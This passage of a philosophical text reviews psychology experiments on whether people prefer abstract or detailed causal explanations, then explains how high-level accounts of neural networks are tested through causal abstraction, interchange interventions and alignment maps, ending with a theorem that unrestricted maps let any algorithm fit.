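Philosophers on every side of this dispute appeal to how people explain things. Weslake and Franklin-Hall cite scientific practice, and the case for "red" starts from the reaction that the exact shade of the pigeon's target is irrelevant. Psychologists have tested for similar reactions in students and paid online participants. Their results bear directly on the dispute only if the experiments compare explanations that give the same what-if answers but differ in abstraction, as "red" and the full list of shades do. Otherwise, people may prefer the coarse explanation because it answers more questions, as the derivative view predicts.

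### Learning causes at the most predictive level

Lien and Cheng (2000), in *Distinguishing Genuine from Spurious Causes*, propose that people represent a cause at the level of abstraction where it best predicts the effect. They measure this by the contrast

Δ*P* = *P*(*E*|*C*) − *P*(*E*|not *C*)

with other causes held constant. Suppose again that the pigeon sees ten equally likely shades and pecks at the four reds. The contrast for "red" is 1. For "scarlet" it is only 1 − 3/9 ≈ 0.67, because the pigeon also pecks at three of the nine other shades. If we widen "red" to include one shade of orange, the contrast is 4/5 − 0 = 0.8. It is therefore highest at "red".

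To test the proposal, Lien and Cheng asked 96 undergraduates to find out what made a plant bloom. The students saw how many plants out of ten bloomed after getting each of 46 substances, which varied in colour and shape. Irregularly shaped substances made most plants bloom for half the students, and cool-coloured ones did for the other half. In the shape group, the average contrast was 0.47 for a variant of one irregular shape, 0.53 for one type of irregular shape, 0.69 for irregular shapes in general and 0.26 for any substance.

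The students then sorted substances by what caused blooming. One test substance had a new type of irregular shape. They could group it with a familiar irregular substance of a different type, or with a regular one of exactly the same colour. In the shape group, 69% chose the irregular one and 25% chose the colour match. In the colour group, 88% chose the colour match.

In the last task, the students learned that four out of five plants had bloomed after getting a test substance in a distant country. They then predicted whether most plants would bloom if the gardener used the substance at home. Lien and Cheng analysed the predictions of students who had sorted the substance as intended. Of these students, the shape group confidently predicted blooming, since all the test substances were irregular. The colour group was much less sure, because it had learned that warm colours like these didn't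 cause blooming. The abstract category thus affected what people expected from an intervention.

The students could also have learned a list of the three irregular shapes they had seen. That list would have covered the same familiar substances as "irregular" does, but given no answer for a new shape. The experiment therefore shows that people learn abstract causes that extend to new cases, but not that they would prefer the abstract cause to a list that already included every case.

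### A taste for concrete detail

In 2017, another group of psychologists reported that people preferred detailed explanations. In one experiment, 61 online participants read a newspaper report of a landslide and rated three explanations of it. The concrete explanation cited a slope of 37 degrees, soil particles 2/64 of an inch across and 13% plant cover. The abstract one cited a steep slope, fine particles and sparse vegetation. The third added irrelevant facts to the concrete explanation, such as the colour of the particles and whether the plants were edible.

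The abstract explanation got the lowest ratings, about half a standard deviation below the concrete one, and the irrelevant facts made no reliable difference. A second group of 61 people showed the same pattern when rating explanations of a poor strawberry harvest. Adding ranges such as "0–5 degrees Celsius" to the abstract explanations didn't improve their ratings, so people didn't prefer the concrete explanations just because they contained numbers.

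Four more experiments each used twelve everyday events and compared two explanations that differed in one detail. The table gives an example from each experiment and the average ratings across all twelve events.

| Participants | Concrete explanation | Alternative | Concrete rating | Alternative rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | Michael crashed after eight vodka shots and three gin and tonics | The same, but also names the bar | 76.2 | 69.7 |
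| 60 | The same drinks | "An excessive amount of alcohol" | 77.1 | 67.3 |
| 44 | Someone breathed too much carbon dioxide and fell ill | The same, but adds that it happened at the school where he works | 74.7 | 73.7 |
| 36 | A warehouse that held ethyl chloride caught fire | It held "a highly flammable material" | 68.2 | 82.5 |

The second and fourth rows show opposite preferences. Most people know that eleven drinks are far too many for a driver, so they can work out from the list of drinks that Michael might not have crashed if he had stayed sober. Few people know that ethyl chloride burns easily, so most can't tell that replacing it with something less flammable might have prevented the fire. Participants preferred detail when they could see how it mattered, and the abstract description when they couldn't. This fits Clarke's point that a weaker fact can help a listener infer what would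 have changed the outcome.

None of these comparisons held the what-if answers fixed. A person who knows the exact slope can also ask what would have happened if it had been five degrees less steep, and "steep" is too vague for that question. Still, the results are some evidence against the view that people generally favour abstraction for its own sake. The landslide participants could see the details while they rated the explanations, and could have preferred the abstract version because it kept only what made a difference.

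They also rated the causes. On average, they agreed more strongly that the landslide was caused by abstract factors such as "steep slope" than by exact ones such as "37 degrees", and they hardly considered the irrelevant facts to be causes at all. The strawberry group showed no reliable difference between abstract and exact factors. So people can prefer a detailed explanation without thinking that the exact values are better causes. In *Experiments on Causal Exclusion*, Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo (2022) examine the related question of whether people treat a cause at one level as ruling out a cause at another.

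### Stability, breadth and guidance

A coarse description can also leave out a condition that the effect depends on. Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships*, tested whether people mind this when the average strength of the cause stays the same. They told 182 online participants about zelmos, lizard-like animals on a fictional planet, some of which got sore antennas after eating yona plants. Eating yonas raised the chance of soreness by about 40 percentage points overall. In the stable version, the increase was about 40 points whether the zelmos drank fresh or salty water. In the unstable version, the chance rose by more than 80 points with salty water and hardly at all with fresh water.

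Participants agreed much less with "eating yonas causes sore antennas" in the unstable version. The relationship's stability accounted for nearly half of the variation in ratings that other factors in the analysis left unexplained. The effect was similar whether the claims were causal or explanatory, and whether they were about zelmos in general or one zelmo called Timmy.

A second experiment, with 393 participants, tested whether people disliked the unstable claim because it was true of fewer animals. The condition that yonas needed in order to work held for 30%, 50% or 70% of the population. People still preferred the stable relationship, and how much they preferred it didn't reliably depend on how common the condition was.

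A third experiment asked 201 people about a vitamin supplement that doubled average bone density. In one version it worked for everybody, and in the other it worked only for people with one of two equally common gene variants. Participants didn't know which variant they had. They were more willing to consider taking the supplement when it worked for everybody, by about 0.4 standard deviations, but they were not reliably more interested in a free brochure or a clinical trial.

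Vasilyeva and colleagues infer that people treat stable relationships as better guides to action even when the expected benefit is the same. But the expected benefits are equal only if each additional gain in bone density is as useful as the one before. To double average density while helping only half the people, the supplement would have to triple density in that half. Someone who needs only moderately stronger bones can sensibly prefer a reliable doubling to an even chance of tripling.

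Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo distinguish two forms of stability in *Stability, breadth and guidance* (2018). One generalization is broader than another if it holds in every background circumstance where the other does, and in some where the other doesn't. Suppose a gene makes people take risks. "The gene causes risk-taking" is broader than "the gene causes bungee-jumping", because people with the gene may have nowhere to bungee-jump but still be able to drive recklessly.

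Guidance is how well a generalization helps people judge when the relationship will hold. "High cholesterol causes heart disease" gives poor guidance, because only low-density cholesterol causes it. "High low-density cholesterol causes heart disease" states the condition that matters, although it isn't broader, since both claims hold in the same circumstances. Similarly, we can improve the claim about yonas by restricting it to zelmos that drink salty water.

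Breadth is often a reason to prefer an abstract explanation, while guidance can be a reason to prefer a detailed one. But the gene example makes the *effect* more abstract, which changes the outcome we are explaining, so it can't show whether a more abstract cause would better explain the same outcome.

The experiments on stability changed the facts but kept the claim the same, including how abstractly it described the cause. In the unstable version, someone who knew only that yonas cause soreness would have been wrong about the zelmos that drank fresh water. The participants' preference therefore fits the derivative view. In *It Depends*, Vasilyeva, Murphy and colleagues studied 141 children aged four to seven and found that their reliance on stability changes as they develop.

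### Compressed causal claims

Kinney and Lombrozo tested abstraction more directly. In Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Building compressed causal models of the world*, they measure the cost of replacing a detailed cause *D* with a coarse cause *A* by the information it loses about the effect:

loss = *I*(*D*;*E*) − *I*(*A*;*E*)

Here they calculate the information from interventions on the causes. Replacing the exact shade of the pigeon's target with "red or not" loses nothing.

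The same measure applies when a claim leaves out a background condition. Suppose half of all zelmos eat yonas and half, independently, drink salty water. If yonas always cause soreness with salty water and never with fresh water, omitting the water loses 0.5 bits. If they cause soreness half the time with either kind of water, omitting it loses nothing. Eating yonas raises the average chance of soreness by 50 percentage points in both cases, so the loss reflects a difference in stability that average strength misses.

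Kinney and Lombrozo predict that people

- prefer a more compressed claim, meaning one that draws fewer distinctions, when everything else is equal,
- balance compression against lost information when it isn't, and
- tolerate losing information that doesn't matter to their decisions.

They use "everything else" to mean the effects of interventions and the decision at hand, both of which stay the same, so the first prediction is close to what we want to test. They report support for all three predictions across six studies with 2,364 participants. The tasks included judging other people's causal claims and producing new ones. They found no sign that people treat grouping the values of a cause differently from omitting a background condition. They also report results that their theory accommodates but Lien and Cheng's contrast measure doesn't predict.

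Two shorter reports by Kinney and Lombrozo support the same theory. In the two experiments in *Evaluations of Causal Claims Reflect a Trade-Off Between Informativeness and Compression*, ratings depended on how much information the compressed claim lost. *Lossy Compression and the Granularity of Causal Representation* (2023) reports three studies with 1,391 participants. People preferred more compressed models when other factors were fixed, and they tolerated some loss of information.

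These results are the best experimental evidence that people prefer abstraction even when it adds no information. But a short claim of the form "*C* causes *E*" leaves out part of the model behind it. Suppose a warm tank turns an insect's wings blue whether or not the tank is humid. "A warm, humid tank causes blue wings" suggests that humidity matters, so people may prefer "a warm tank" because the longer claim is misleading. To rule this out, researchers could state what happens at each combination of temperature and humidity, just as the full list states what the pigeon does at each shade.

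Listeners can also learn about the speaker from the details in a claim. Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Tell me your (cognitive) budget, and I'll tell you what you value*, compare the claim that living among many families with children increases bicycle purchases with a version that adds that the neighbourhood is affluent. Adding this detail may show that affluence is important to how the speaker thinks about society, and a listener could like or dislike the longer claim for that reason, regardless of how well it explains bicycle purchases.

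### Why the results differ

Kinney and Lombrozo suggest that people preferred concrete explanations because the landslide was a single event. Explaining why one particular thing happened is a different task from identifying a pattern, such as that smoking causes cancer. This is plausible, since someone who asks about a particular accident may want to know more about it. But the stability experiments found similar effects for general claims and single cases, so the distinction between the two doesn't affect every preference about causal claims.

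The results also depend on what participants are asked. In the landslide experiment, people rated the abstract factors higher than the concrete ones as causes, but they rated the concrete explanation higher than the abstract one. An experiment that asks whether "*C* causes *E*" is a good claim could therefore miss the preference for detail that people show when they judge an account of what happened.

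| Task | What people favoured | Were the what-if answers fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Sort substances and predict blooming | The level that best predicted the effect | No, only the abstract category covered new shapes |
| Rate explanations of single events | Detail, unless its relevance was obscure | No, exact values allow more precise answers |
| Judge stable and unstable claims | Stable relationships | No, the unstable claim was wrong for some cases |
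| Judge more and less compressed claims | Compression, if it lost little that mattered | In the underlying model, but perhaps not in what the claims suggest |

Concrete details may also help people imagine what happened. Aronowitz and Lombrozo, in *Abstractive Explanation, Experiential Explanation*, point out that people often answer why-questions with stories, although most theories about the purpose of explanation call for general relationships. A person who pictures Michael ordering his eleventh drink may feel that they understand the crash better, even if the word "excessive" already explains why he lost control.

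People's goals also affect what they notice and remember. In the manuscript *Constructing Causal Stories*, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2026) report three experiments in which people misremembered what had happened. The researchers take the results to support the view that people make predictions with causal models built around information relevant to their goals. This fits Kinney and Lombrozo's third prediction, but it concerns which models people build, not which of two equally informative models explains better.

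### From preferences to explanatory value

Both the economy view and the independent-value view predict that people will prefer the compressed claim when it gives exactly the same answers. To separate the two views, an experimenter would have to vary how much effort it takes to get those answers. One group could memorize a list of responses to every shade, while another could look up any answer instantly. If the preference for "red" disappeared in the second group, this would support the economy view as an account of why people prefer abstraction.

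The landslide ratings hint at how people behave when detail takes little effort. The economy view alone would predict that participants were indifferent once they had read the facts, but they preferred the exact figures. They might have done so because exact figures are useful for other questions too, as in Hitchcock's example of the picture whose weight also affects the cost of shipping.

If Strevens's theory is meant to describe how people explain things in everyday life, he has to account for participants who preferred "37 degrees" to "steep" when asked only why there was a landslide. If it is meant to describe scientific explanation, the ratings of online participants are weaker evidence, and we would want similar experiments with scientists working in their own fields.

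People can also be wrong about what explains an outcome. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and her colleagues found that people valued neuroscience in explanations of behaviour even when it explained nothing. Participants in the landslide experiment gave high ratings to an explanation that mentioned edible plants, even though they judged that the plants' edibility had almost nothing to do with the landslide. Few philosophers would conclude from these ratings that edibility helps explain landslides, though Bradley might welcome the extra information.

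The same caution would apply if people still preferred "red" when the full list took no effort to use. That preference would count against the claim that people value abstraction only for the effort it saves at the time, but it could still be a habit formed in cases where detail takes effort to use. Someone who thinks the full list explains the pecking equally well could accept the finding and regard the habit as a mistake.

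## How are high-level explanations of neural networks tested by intervention?

We can test an abstract explanation of an artificial neural network directly, without relying on people's preferences, which are an uncertain guide to what explains an outcome. A neural network is a program in which simple units pass numbers to one another through a series of layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes on the resulting number, called its activation. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the network does its task well, so nobody decides in advance what the activations in the middle layers will stand for.

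Anyone with a copy of the network can change an activation and calculate what the output would have been. A complete detailed explanation is therefore available, whereas nobody can derive share prices from particle physics. An abstract explanation of the network has to be judged against this detailed one.

### A network as a causal model

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe both the network and its abstract explanation as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that determines its value from the values of others. In the network's model, the variables are the inputs, the activations and the output, and the weights determine the functions. To intervene on an activation, in Woodward's sense, we replace its function with a constant and recalculate everything that comes later.

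The explanation is a second causal model with fewer variables than the network. To compare the two, we need an alignment map, a function that matches the network's internal states to values of a high-level variable.

### Two routes to the same answer

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, define what it takes for two causal models to agree. (This is the computer scientist Paul Rubenstein, not the philosopher Ezra Rubenstein.) Let *τ* translate states of the detailed model *L* into states of the high-level model *H*, and let *ω* translate the permitted interventions on *L* into interventions on *H*. Then *H* is an exact transformation of *L* if, for every permitted intervention *i*,

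*τ*(result of *i* in *L*) = result of *ω*(*i*) in *H*

If chance is involved, the two sides are probability distributions. The map *ω* must also cover every permitted intervention on *H* and preserve the ordering in which some interventions extend others. Intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result must give the same outcome as translating the intervention first and carrying it out in the high-level model.

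For example, suppose that *Y*₁ = *X*₁ + 3*X*₂ and *Y*₂ = 2*X*₁. If we set *X*₁ = 4 and *X*₂ = 0, then *Y*₁ = 4 and *Y*₂ = 8. If we set *X*₁ = 0 and *X*₂ = 4, then *Y*₁ = 12 and *Y*₂ = 0. The average of the *Y*s is 6 both times, which is three times the average of the *X*s. A model with only the two averages is therefore an exact transformation of the detailed one, as long as we always set both *X*s together. Rubenstein and colleagues prove this for any number of variables, provided each *X* has the same total influence on the *Y*s.

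Total cholesterol fails the test because one diet can raise it by raising low-density cholesterol, which is harmful, and another by raising high-density cholesterol, which protects against heart disease. No single effect of total cholesterol on heart disease matches the results of both diets. According to Rubenstein and colleagues, this is why early experiments on total cholesterol seemed to contradict one another.

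Beckers and Halpern (2018) argue in *Abstracting Causal Models* that exact transformation is too easy to achieve. Suppose *X*₂ copies *X*₁ in one model, and the two variables are unrelated in a second. We permit only interventions on *X*₁ in the first model, and only interventions that set both variables to the same value in the second. If we translate "set *X*₁ to 1" as "set both to 1", each model is an exact transformation of the other, although *X*₁ causes *X*₂ only in the first.

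To prevent this, Beckers and Halpern derive the translation of interventions from the translation of states. The strictest of their definitions is constructive abstraction. Besides requiring that the two routes agree for every high-level intervention, it requires us to

- sort the detailed variables into separate groups, one for each high-level variable and perhaps one that we ignore, and
- calculate each high-level variable from its own group alone.

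In a constructive abstraction, no two high-level variables can depend on the same detailed variable. Kinetic and potential energy are not a constructive abstraction of an object's mass, speed and height, because both depend on the mass. The rule also excludes the variable *U* from the pigeon example, which was 1 if the target was red or somebody tickled the pigeon, but not both. If the detailed variables are colour and tickling, *Red* and *U* both depend on colour. But someone who started with *Red* and *U* as the detailed variables would have to exclude *Tickle* for the same reason, so the definition doesn't tell us which variables to start from. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes constructive abstraction as perhaps the paradigmatic kind of abstraction, and as particularly useful for AI models.

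### Which values can we group together?

Krzysztof Chalupka and his colleagues build coarse variables from measured effects. In *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014), they start with the pixels of an image and look for the feature that causes some behaviour. Two images belong to the same class if the behaviour would be equally likely whichever one was shown. For the pigeon, this method would give "red or not" without anyone proposing it. It would also group 3 with 22 in Sober and Shapiro's example, since it sorts only by effects.

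They also prove that we can generally form these classes by merging classes found through observation alone. An experimenter then needs to try only one image from each observed class. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) gives a procedure that finds coarse effects as well as coarse causes.

Real data often don't allow such clean groups. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, note that existing definitions of causal abstraction let us merge two values only if their later effects agree. In their example, an insurance claim succeeds with probability 0.9 under one cheap plan and 0.1 under another, so the effect of choosing "a cheap plan" is ambiguous, as is the effect of changing the plant's total water. They propose treating an intervention on a coarse variable as a random choice among the detailed interventions it covers.

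The effect of buying a cheap plan then depends on how we choose between the good cheap plan and the bad one. In the example, 80% of the cheap plans one company sells are the good one, and 80% of those another company sells are the bad one. If we use each company's own mix, a cheap plan leads to a successful claim 74% of the time at the first company and 26% at the second. The company therefore affects the success rate even when we hold "cheap" fixed, although in the detailed model it matters only through the choice of plan.

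### Swapping internal states

Since about 2020, researchers have tested explanations of networks with interchange interventions, which replace part of a network's internal state during one run with the corresponding part from another run. One version of the method is also known as activation patching. Suppose a network adds three digits *a*, *b* and *c*, and we think it first calculates *S* = *a* + *b* and then adds *c*. We also have a hypothesis about which activations stand for *S*. To test it, we

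1. run the network on (1, 2, 3), where it answers 6,
2. run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations that are supposed to stand for *S*, which is now 9, and
3. run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but insert the recorded activations and let the network finish.

If the hypothesis is right, the network now adds 9 and 3 and answers 12. The test addresses a what-if question about the original run: what would the answer have been if *S* had been 9?

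Merely reading *S* off the activations would be weaker evidence, because a network can carry information that it never uses. The swap also uses only states that the network produces, whereas inserting arbitrary numbers might put it into a state that never occurs in normal use.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such predictions that are correct. Three digits give 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, so in larger tasks researchers usually test a sample. The table shows what would happen if the activations carried something other than *S* but the rest of the network still added correctly.

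| What the swapped activations carry | Answer in the example | Accuracy over all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 100% |
| *a* alone | 9 | 10% |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 15 | 10% |
| Nothing that the network uses later | 6 | 6.7% |

The last row isn't zero because two inputs sometimes have the same *S*, and then the hypothesis correctly predicts that the swap changes nothing. In tasks with yes-or-no answers, swapping irrelevant activations can give an accuracy of 50% or more. We therefore have to compare any accuracy with the one we would get from an irrelevant swap.

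This accuracy, like the score for the dial and the light bulb, is the share of what-if questions answered correctly. It includes no penalty for detail or reward for abstraction.

### What it takes to implement a computation

Geiger, Harding and Icard use these ideas to say when a physical system implements a computation. In their main example, the task is to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. People and chimpanzees can learn this task, while pigeons have not shown that they can.

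A natural procedure is to compare the objects in each pair and then compare the results. Let the inputs *A*₁ to *A*₄ each be 0 or 1. Then *B*₁ is 1 if *A*₁ = *A*₂, *B*₂ is 1 if *A*₃ = *A*₄, and the answer *C* is 1 if *B*₁ = *B*₂.

The example also includes a small network with thirteen variables: four inputs, two layers of four units each, and one output. The first layer calculates

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)

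*h*₃ = max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄), *h*₄ = max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃)

Let *p* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ and *q* = *h*₃ + *h*₄. With inputs of 0 and 1, *p* is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and *q* does the same for the second pair. The second layer calculates max(0, *p* − *q*), max(0, *q* − *p*), *p* and *q*, and the output combines them as

*y* = max(0, |*p* − *q*| − 0.99(*p* + *q*))

This is 0 when *p* and *q* are equal and 0.01 when they differ.

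The alignment map sets *B*₁ to 1 when *h*₁ = *h*₂, *B*₂ to 1 when *h*₃ = *h*₄, and *C* to 1 when *y* is 0 or less. To test the map, we can run the network on (0, 1, 0, 1). The two values in each pair differ, so *y* is 0 and the answer is yes. We then insert *h*₁ and *h*₂ from a run on (1, 1, 0, 1), where both are 0 because the values in the first pair match. Now *p* is 0 and *q* is 1, so *y* becomes 0.01 and the answer becomes no, as the three-step procedure predicts. The 16 inputs form 256 ordered pairs, and each pair can be used to test *B*₁ or *B*₂. The procedure predicts the network's answer correctly in all 512 tests.

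The three-step procedure leaves out detail in both of the ways Franklin-Hall describes. It groups values, because *B*₁ is 0 for both kinds of mismatch, while (*h*₁, *h*₂) is (1, 0) for one kind and (0, 1) for the other. It also omits a mechanism, because no part of the procedure corresponds to the second layer.

Trained networks often spread one variable over many units. Suppose the adding network has two units with activations *u*₁ = 2*S* − *c* and *u*₂ = *S* + 2*c*, and calculates its answer as (*u*₁ + 3*u*₂)/5. The activations are 3 and 9 for (1, 2, 3), and 12 and 21 for (4, 5, 6). If we run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace *u*₁ with its value for (4, 5, 6), the network answers 7.8. If we replace only *u*₂, it answers 13.2. But *S* = (2*u*₁ + *u*₂)/5, so we can change *S* from 3 to 9 and keep *c* at 3 by setting both activations to 15, and the network then answers 12.

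In 2023, Geiger and others introduced distributed alignment search, in which a computer learns how to rotate a network's activations so that a chosen part of them lines up with a high-level variable. In a network trained on the task with two pairs, they couldn't match *B*₁ and *B*₂ to groups of units directly, but they could after rotating the activations. This rotation is the same kind of step as Knox's change of variables for the two masses on springs.

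Geiger and colleagues call a reversible change of variables a translation. On their account, a system implements a computation if the computation is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. Whether a system meets this test depends on which class of translations we permit, such as all rotations. If we permit every translation, any algorithm that gives the right answers passes under mild conditions, so the test becomes trivial.

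One of their examples shows how much a translation can change. In another circuit for the same task, *D*₁ records whether the first pair matches, *D*₂ already contains the final answer, and *C* copies *D*₂. No variable records whether the second pair matches. We can still recover *B*₂, because it is 1 exactly when *D*₁ = *D*₂. But to set *B*₁ to 0, we have to set *D*₁ to 0 and give *D*₂ a new function that makes it 1 when the second pair differs. To decide whether this circuit really compares the second pair, we again have to decide, as with *Red* and *U*, whether two changes to one set of variables count as a single change to another.

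Geiger and colleagues also adopt three conditions for an internal state to represent a property: the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the state can be wrong. In the adding network, inserting the state for 9 into a run on 1 and 2 makes the network misrepresent their sum and so give the wrong answer.

Errors are hard to define when a network follows a procedure almost perfectly. Suppose the network treats one mismatched pair as a match. Strictly, it then implements a messier procedure that includes this exception, and under that procedure its state isn't wrong. We can call the state an error only if we prefer the simpler procedure, even though that procedure answers slightly fewer what-if questions correctly.

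### Where a hypothesis holds and where it fails

An average accuracy doesn't show whether a hypothesis works perfectly for some inputs and badly for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, propose a way to separate these two groups of inputs. They keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, and connect two inputs if swapping states between them gives the predicted result in both directions. They then look for large sets in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected, and train a classifier to predict which set a new input belongs to.

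They first tried this on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model that they had trained to compute the logical formula (*o*₁ and *o*₂) or *o*₃. Each of *o*₁, *o*₂ and *o*₃ is a simple comparison that is true half the time. They started by hypothesizing only that the final answer appears somewhere inside the network. One early location had an accuracy of about 0.78, well above chance.

The inputs fell into two sets, one where "*o*₁ and *o*₂" was false and one where it was true. In the first set the answer always equals *o*₃, so a state that carries only *o*₃ looks as if it carries the whole answer. We can check this by assuming the state carried exactly *o*₃. The prediction would then be right whenever the inserted *o*₃ was true. When it was false, the prediction would be right only if "*o*₁ and *o*₂" had the same value in both inputs. The expected accuracy is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.25² +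 0.75²) ≈ 0.81, close to what Li and colleagues measured.

They added "*o*₁ and *o*₂" to the hypothesis as a separate variable, repeated the procedure, and recovered the whole formula, (*o*₁ and *o*₂) or *o*₃. The network could have used the equivalent formula (*o*₁ or *o*₃) and (*o*₂ or *o*₃) instead. The two formulas give the same answer to every what-if question about the inputs, but their intermediate steps differ, so interventions inside the network can distinguish them.

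Li and colleagues also studied Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model from Google. They gave it ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and asked a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer using the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of pairs of inputs passed the test in both directions. The hypothesis worked well for the first three statements and the last one, and poorly for the six in between. Earlier researchers had found this pattern by checking each position separately.

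For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, they looked for a state that carries the language spoken in a city. Accuracy was only 14.3% over all cities, but about 98% within a set of mostly English-speaking cities and within another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones. These high figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the hypothesis predicts that the answer will still be English if we swap states between two English-speaking cities, and a state unrelated to language would pass the same test. The formula has the same problem in the set where "*o*₁ and *o*₂" is true, because the answer there is always "true". High accuracy within a set is stronger evidence when the predicted answers vary, as they do in the set where the answer equals *o*₃.

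Li and colleagues acknowledge that somebody still has to specify the task and supply a first hypothesis. They mostly tested hypotheses with a single variable, and they expect large sets of well-explained inputs to be harder to find when several variables interact.

### Finding variables without a hypothesis

People can propose a procedure for adding digits because they know how to add, but they may have no idea what to propose for a network that predicts how proteins fold. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) therefore try to learn the high-level variables from the network's activations.

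One proof assumes that a few hidden factors carry all the influence from earlier units to later ones. Each factor summarizes a set of earlier units and affects a set of later ones. Under this assumption, the model made up of the factors matches the detailed one in a sense slightly stronger than exact transformation.

To make the factors unique, Saulus and colleagues assume that each factor has at least one "anchor" unit that feeds into no other factor, and at least one that no other factor affects. We can then work out which units belong to which factor from the pattern of connections. This is less strict than constructive abstraction, because most units can contribute to several factors. They also assume that the number of factors is known.

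In simulations with known true factors, the average correlation between learned and true factors was 0.83 when at least some of the relationships were linear and 0.63 when none were. The drop was expected, because without linear relationships the paper's theory guarantees recovery of the factors only up to an arbitrary relabelling of their values.

They also trained five small networks to tell whether a number below one million is divisible by 6, which people usually check by testing whether it is divisible by both 2 and 3. The method learned three factors from the 96 activations in each network. On a measure of dependence that runs from 0 to 1, these factors scored an average of 0.72 for the concepts people would use and 0.07 for irrelevant ones such as divisibility by 7. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2, but divisibility by 3 scored only 0.32 on the dependence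 measure.

Divisibility by 7 is a weak baseline, because even a factor that only tracked the network's final answer would correlate with divisibility by 2 and by 3, at about 0.45 and 0.63 if all numbers are equally likely. The 0.80 for divisibility by 2 is well above what the answer alone would produce, but the 0.32 for divisibility by 3 is below it, which gives little reason to think that the networks check for 3 as a separate step. Saulus and colleagues suggest that the networks may use some other rule that works only up to a million.

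These scores measure how closely the factors follow the concepts, not what happens when a factor is changed. An interchange intervention would test this more directly. For example, we could run a network on 9, which is divisible by 3 but not by 2, and replace its factor for divisibility by 2 with the value from a run on 8. If the factor does what its correlation suggests, and the network checks for 3 separately, the network should now answer that 9 is divisible by 6. Saulus and colleagues leave it to future work to change a network's behaviour through the learned factors.

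## If many high-level accounts pass the same tests, what makes one explanatory?

The result of an interchange intervention depends on both the network and the alignment map, because the map determines which activations we replace and what we replace them with. Several high-level accounts of one network can pass this test, each under its own map. If we put no limit on the map, almost any account passes, and we need some other reason to say that one of them explains what the network does.

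### Two accounts of one network

Consider a network that adds three digits *a*, *b* and *c*. Its middle layer has three units with activations

*u*₁ = *a* + *b*, *u*₂ = *c*, *u*₃ = *a*

and its answer is *u*₁ + *u*₂. The unit *u*₃ is idle, since nothing later in the network uses it. The natural account, as before, is that the network adds *a* and *b* first and then adds *c*. If we insert the value of *u*₁ from a run on (4, 5, 7) into a run on (1, 2, 3), the network answers 12, as this account predicts.

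On a rival account, the network adds *b* and *c* first and then adds *a*. The intermediate variable is then *T* = *b* + *c*, which we can calculate from the activations as *u*₁ + *u*₂ − *u*₃. To change *T* while keeping *u*₂ and *u*₃ fixed, we set *u*₁ to *T* − *u*₂ + *u*₃. In the run on (4, 5, 7), *T* is 12. To insert this value into the run on (1, 2, 3), we set *u*₁ to 12 − 3 + 1 = 10, and the network outputs 13, as the rival account predicts. This works for every pair of inputs, because *u*₁ + *u*₂ always equals *T* + *u*₃, and *u*₃ is *a*.

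Both accounts score 100%, although they differ on which digits the network adds first. Changing the idle unit doesn't distinguish them either. If we raise *u*₃ from 1 to 5 and leave the other units alone, the answer stays the same. This change is irrelevant on the natural account, while on the rival account it raises the stored value of *a* by 4 and lowers *T* by 4, so the two effects cancel. The variables *Red* and *U* raised the same problem in the pigeon example.

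*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), by Maxime Méloux and others, showed that real networks have this problem too. They trained small networks on logical functions and listed every candidate explanation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues summarize the result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), writing that several algorithms can align with one network, and one algorithm can align with different parts of it. They then prove a much stronger result.

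### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

Their theorem assumes that

- the possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, as we could number all finite strings of text,
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer,
- in every layer, for each possible answer, some setting of the activations leads to that answer,
- the network has enough units, in suitable layers, to match each variable of the algorithm to a unit of its own and leave a spare unit in every layer, and
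- the network does the task correctly.

Under these assumptions, *any* algorithm for the task passes every interchange intervention under some reversible alignment map. We can see why from the three digits. To make an algorithm fit, we

1. give each input a serial number, such as 123 for (1, 2, 3), and describe the resulting activations by a code that repeats this number in every position,
2. match each variable of the algorithm to one position, from which we can work out the variable's value because the serial number identifies the input,
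3. note that a swap produces a mixed code, such as 457 in one position and 123 in the others, which no ordinary run produces, and
4. translate each mixed code back into activations that make the network give whatever answer the algorithm predicts.

For the mixed code in step 3, we would choose activations that lead to 13 if we wanted the network to add *b* and *c* first, or to 12 if we wanted it to add *a* and *b* first. Such activations exist by the third assumption. Small changes to them leave the answer the same, so there are uncountably many to choose from. Since there are only countably many mixed codes, each can have its own activations, which keeps the map reversible.

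With 1,000 inputs and one swapped variable, there are 999,000 mixed codes, and we have built the right answer to each into the map. The network does give these answers, but only because we chose its activations to produce them. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. They prove that a suitable map exists, but they don't prove that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

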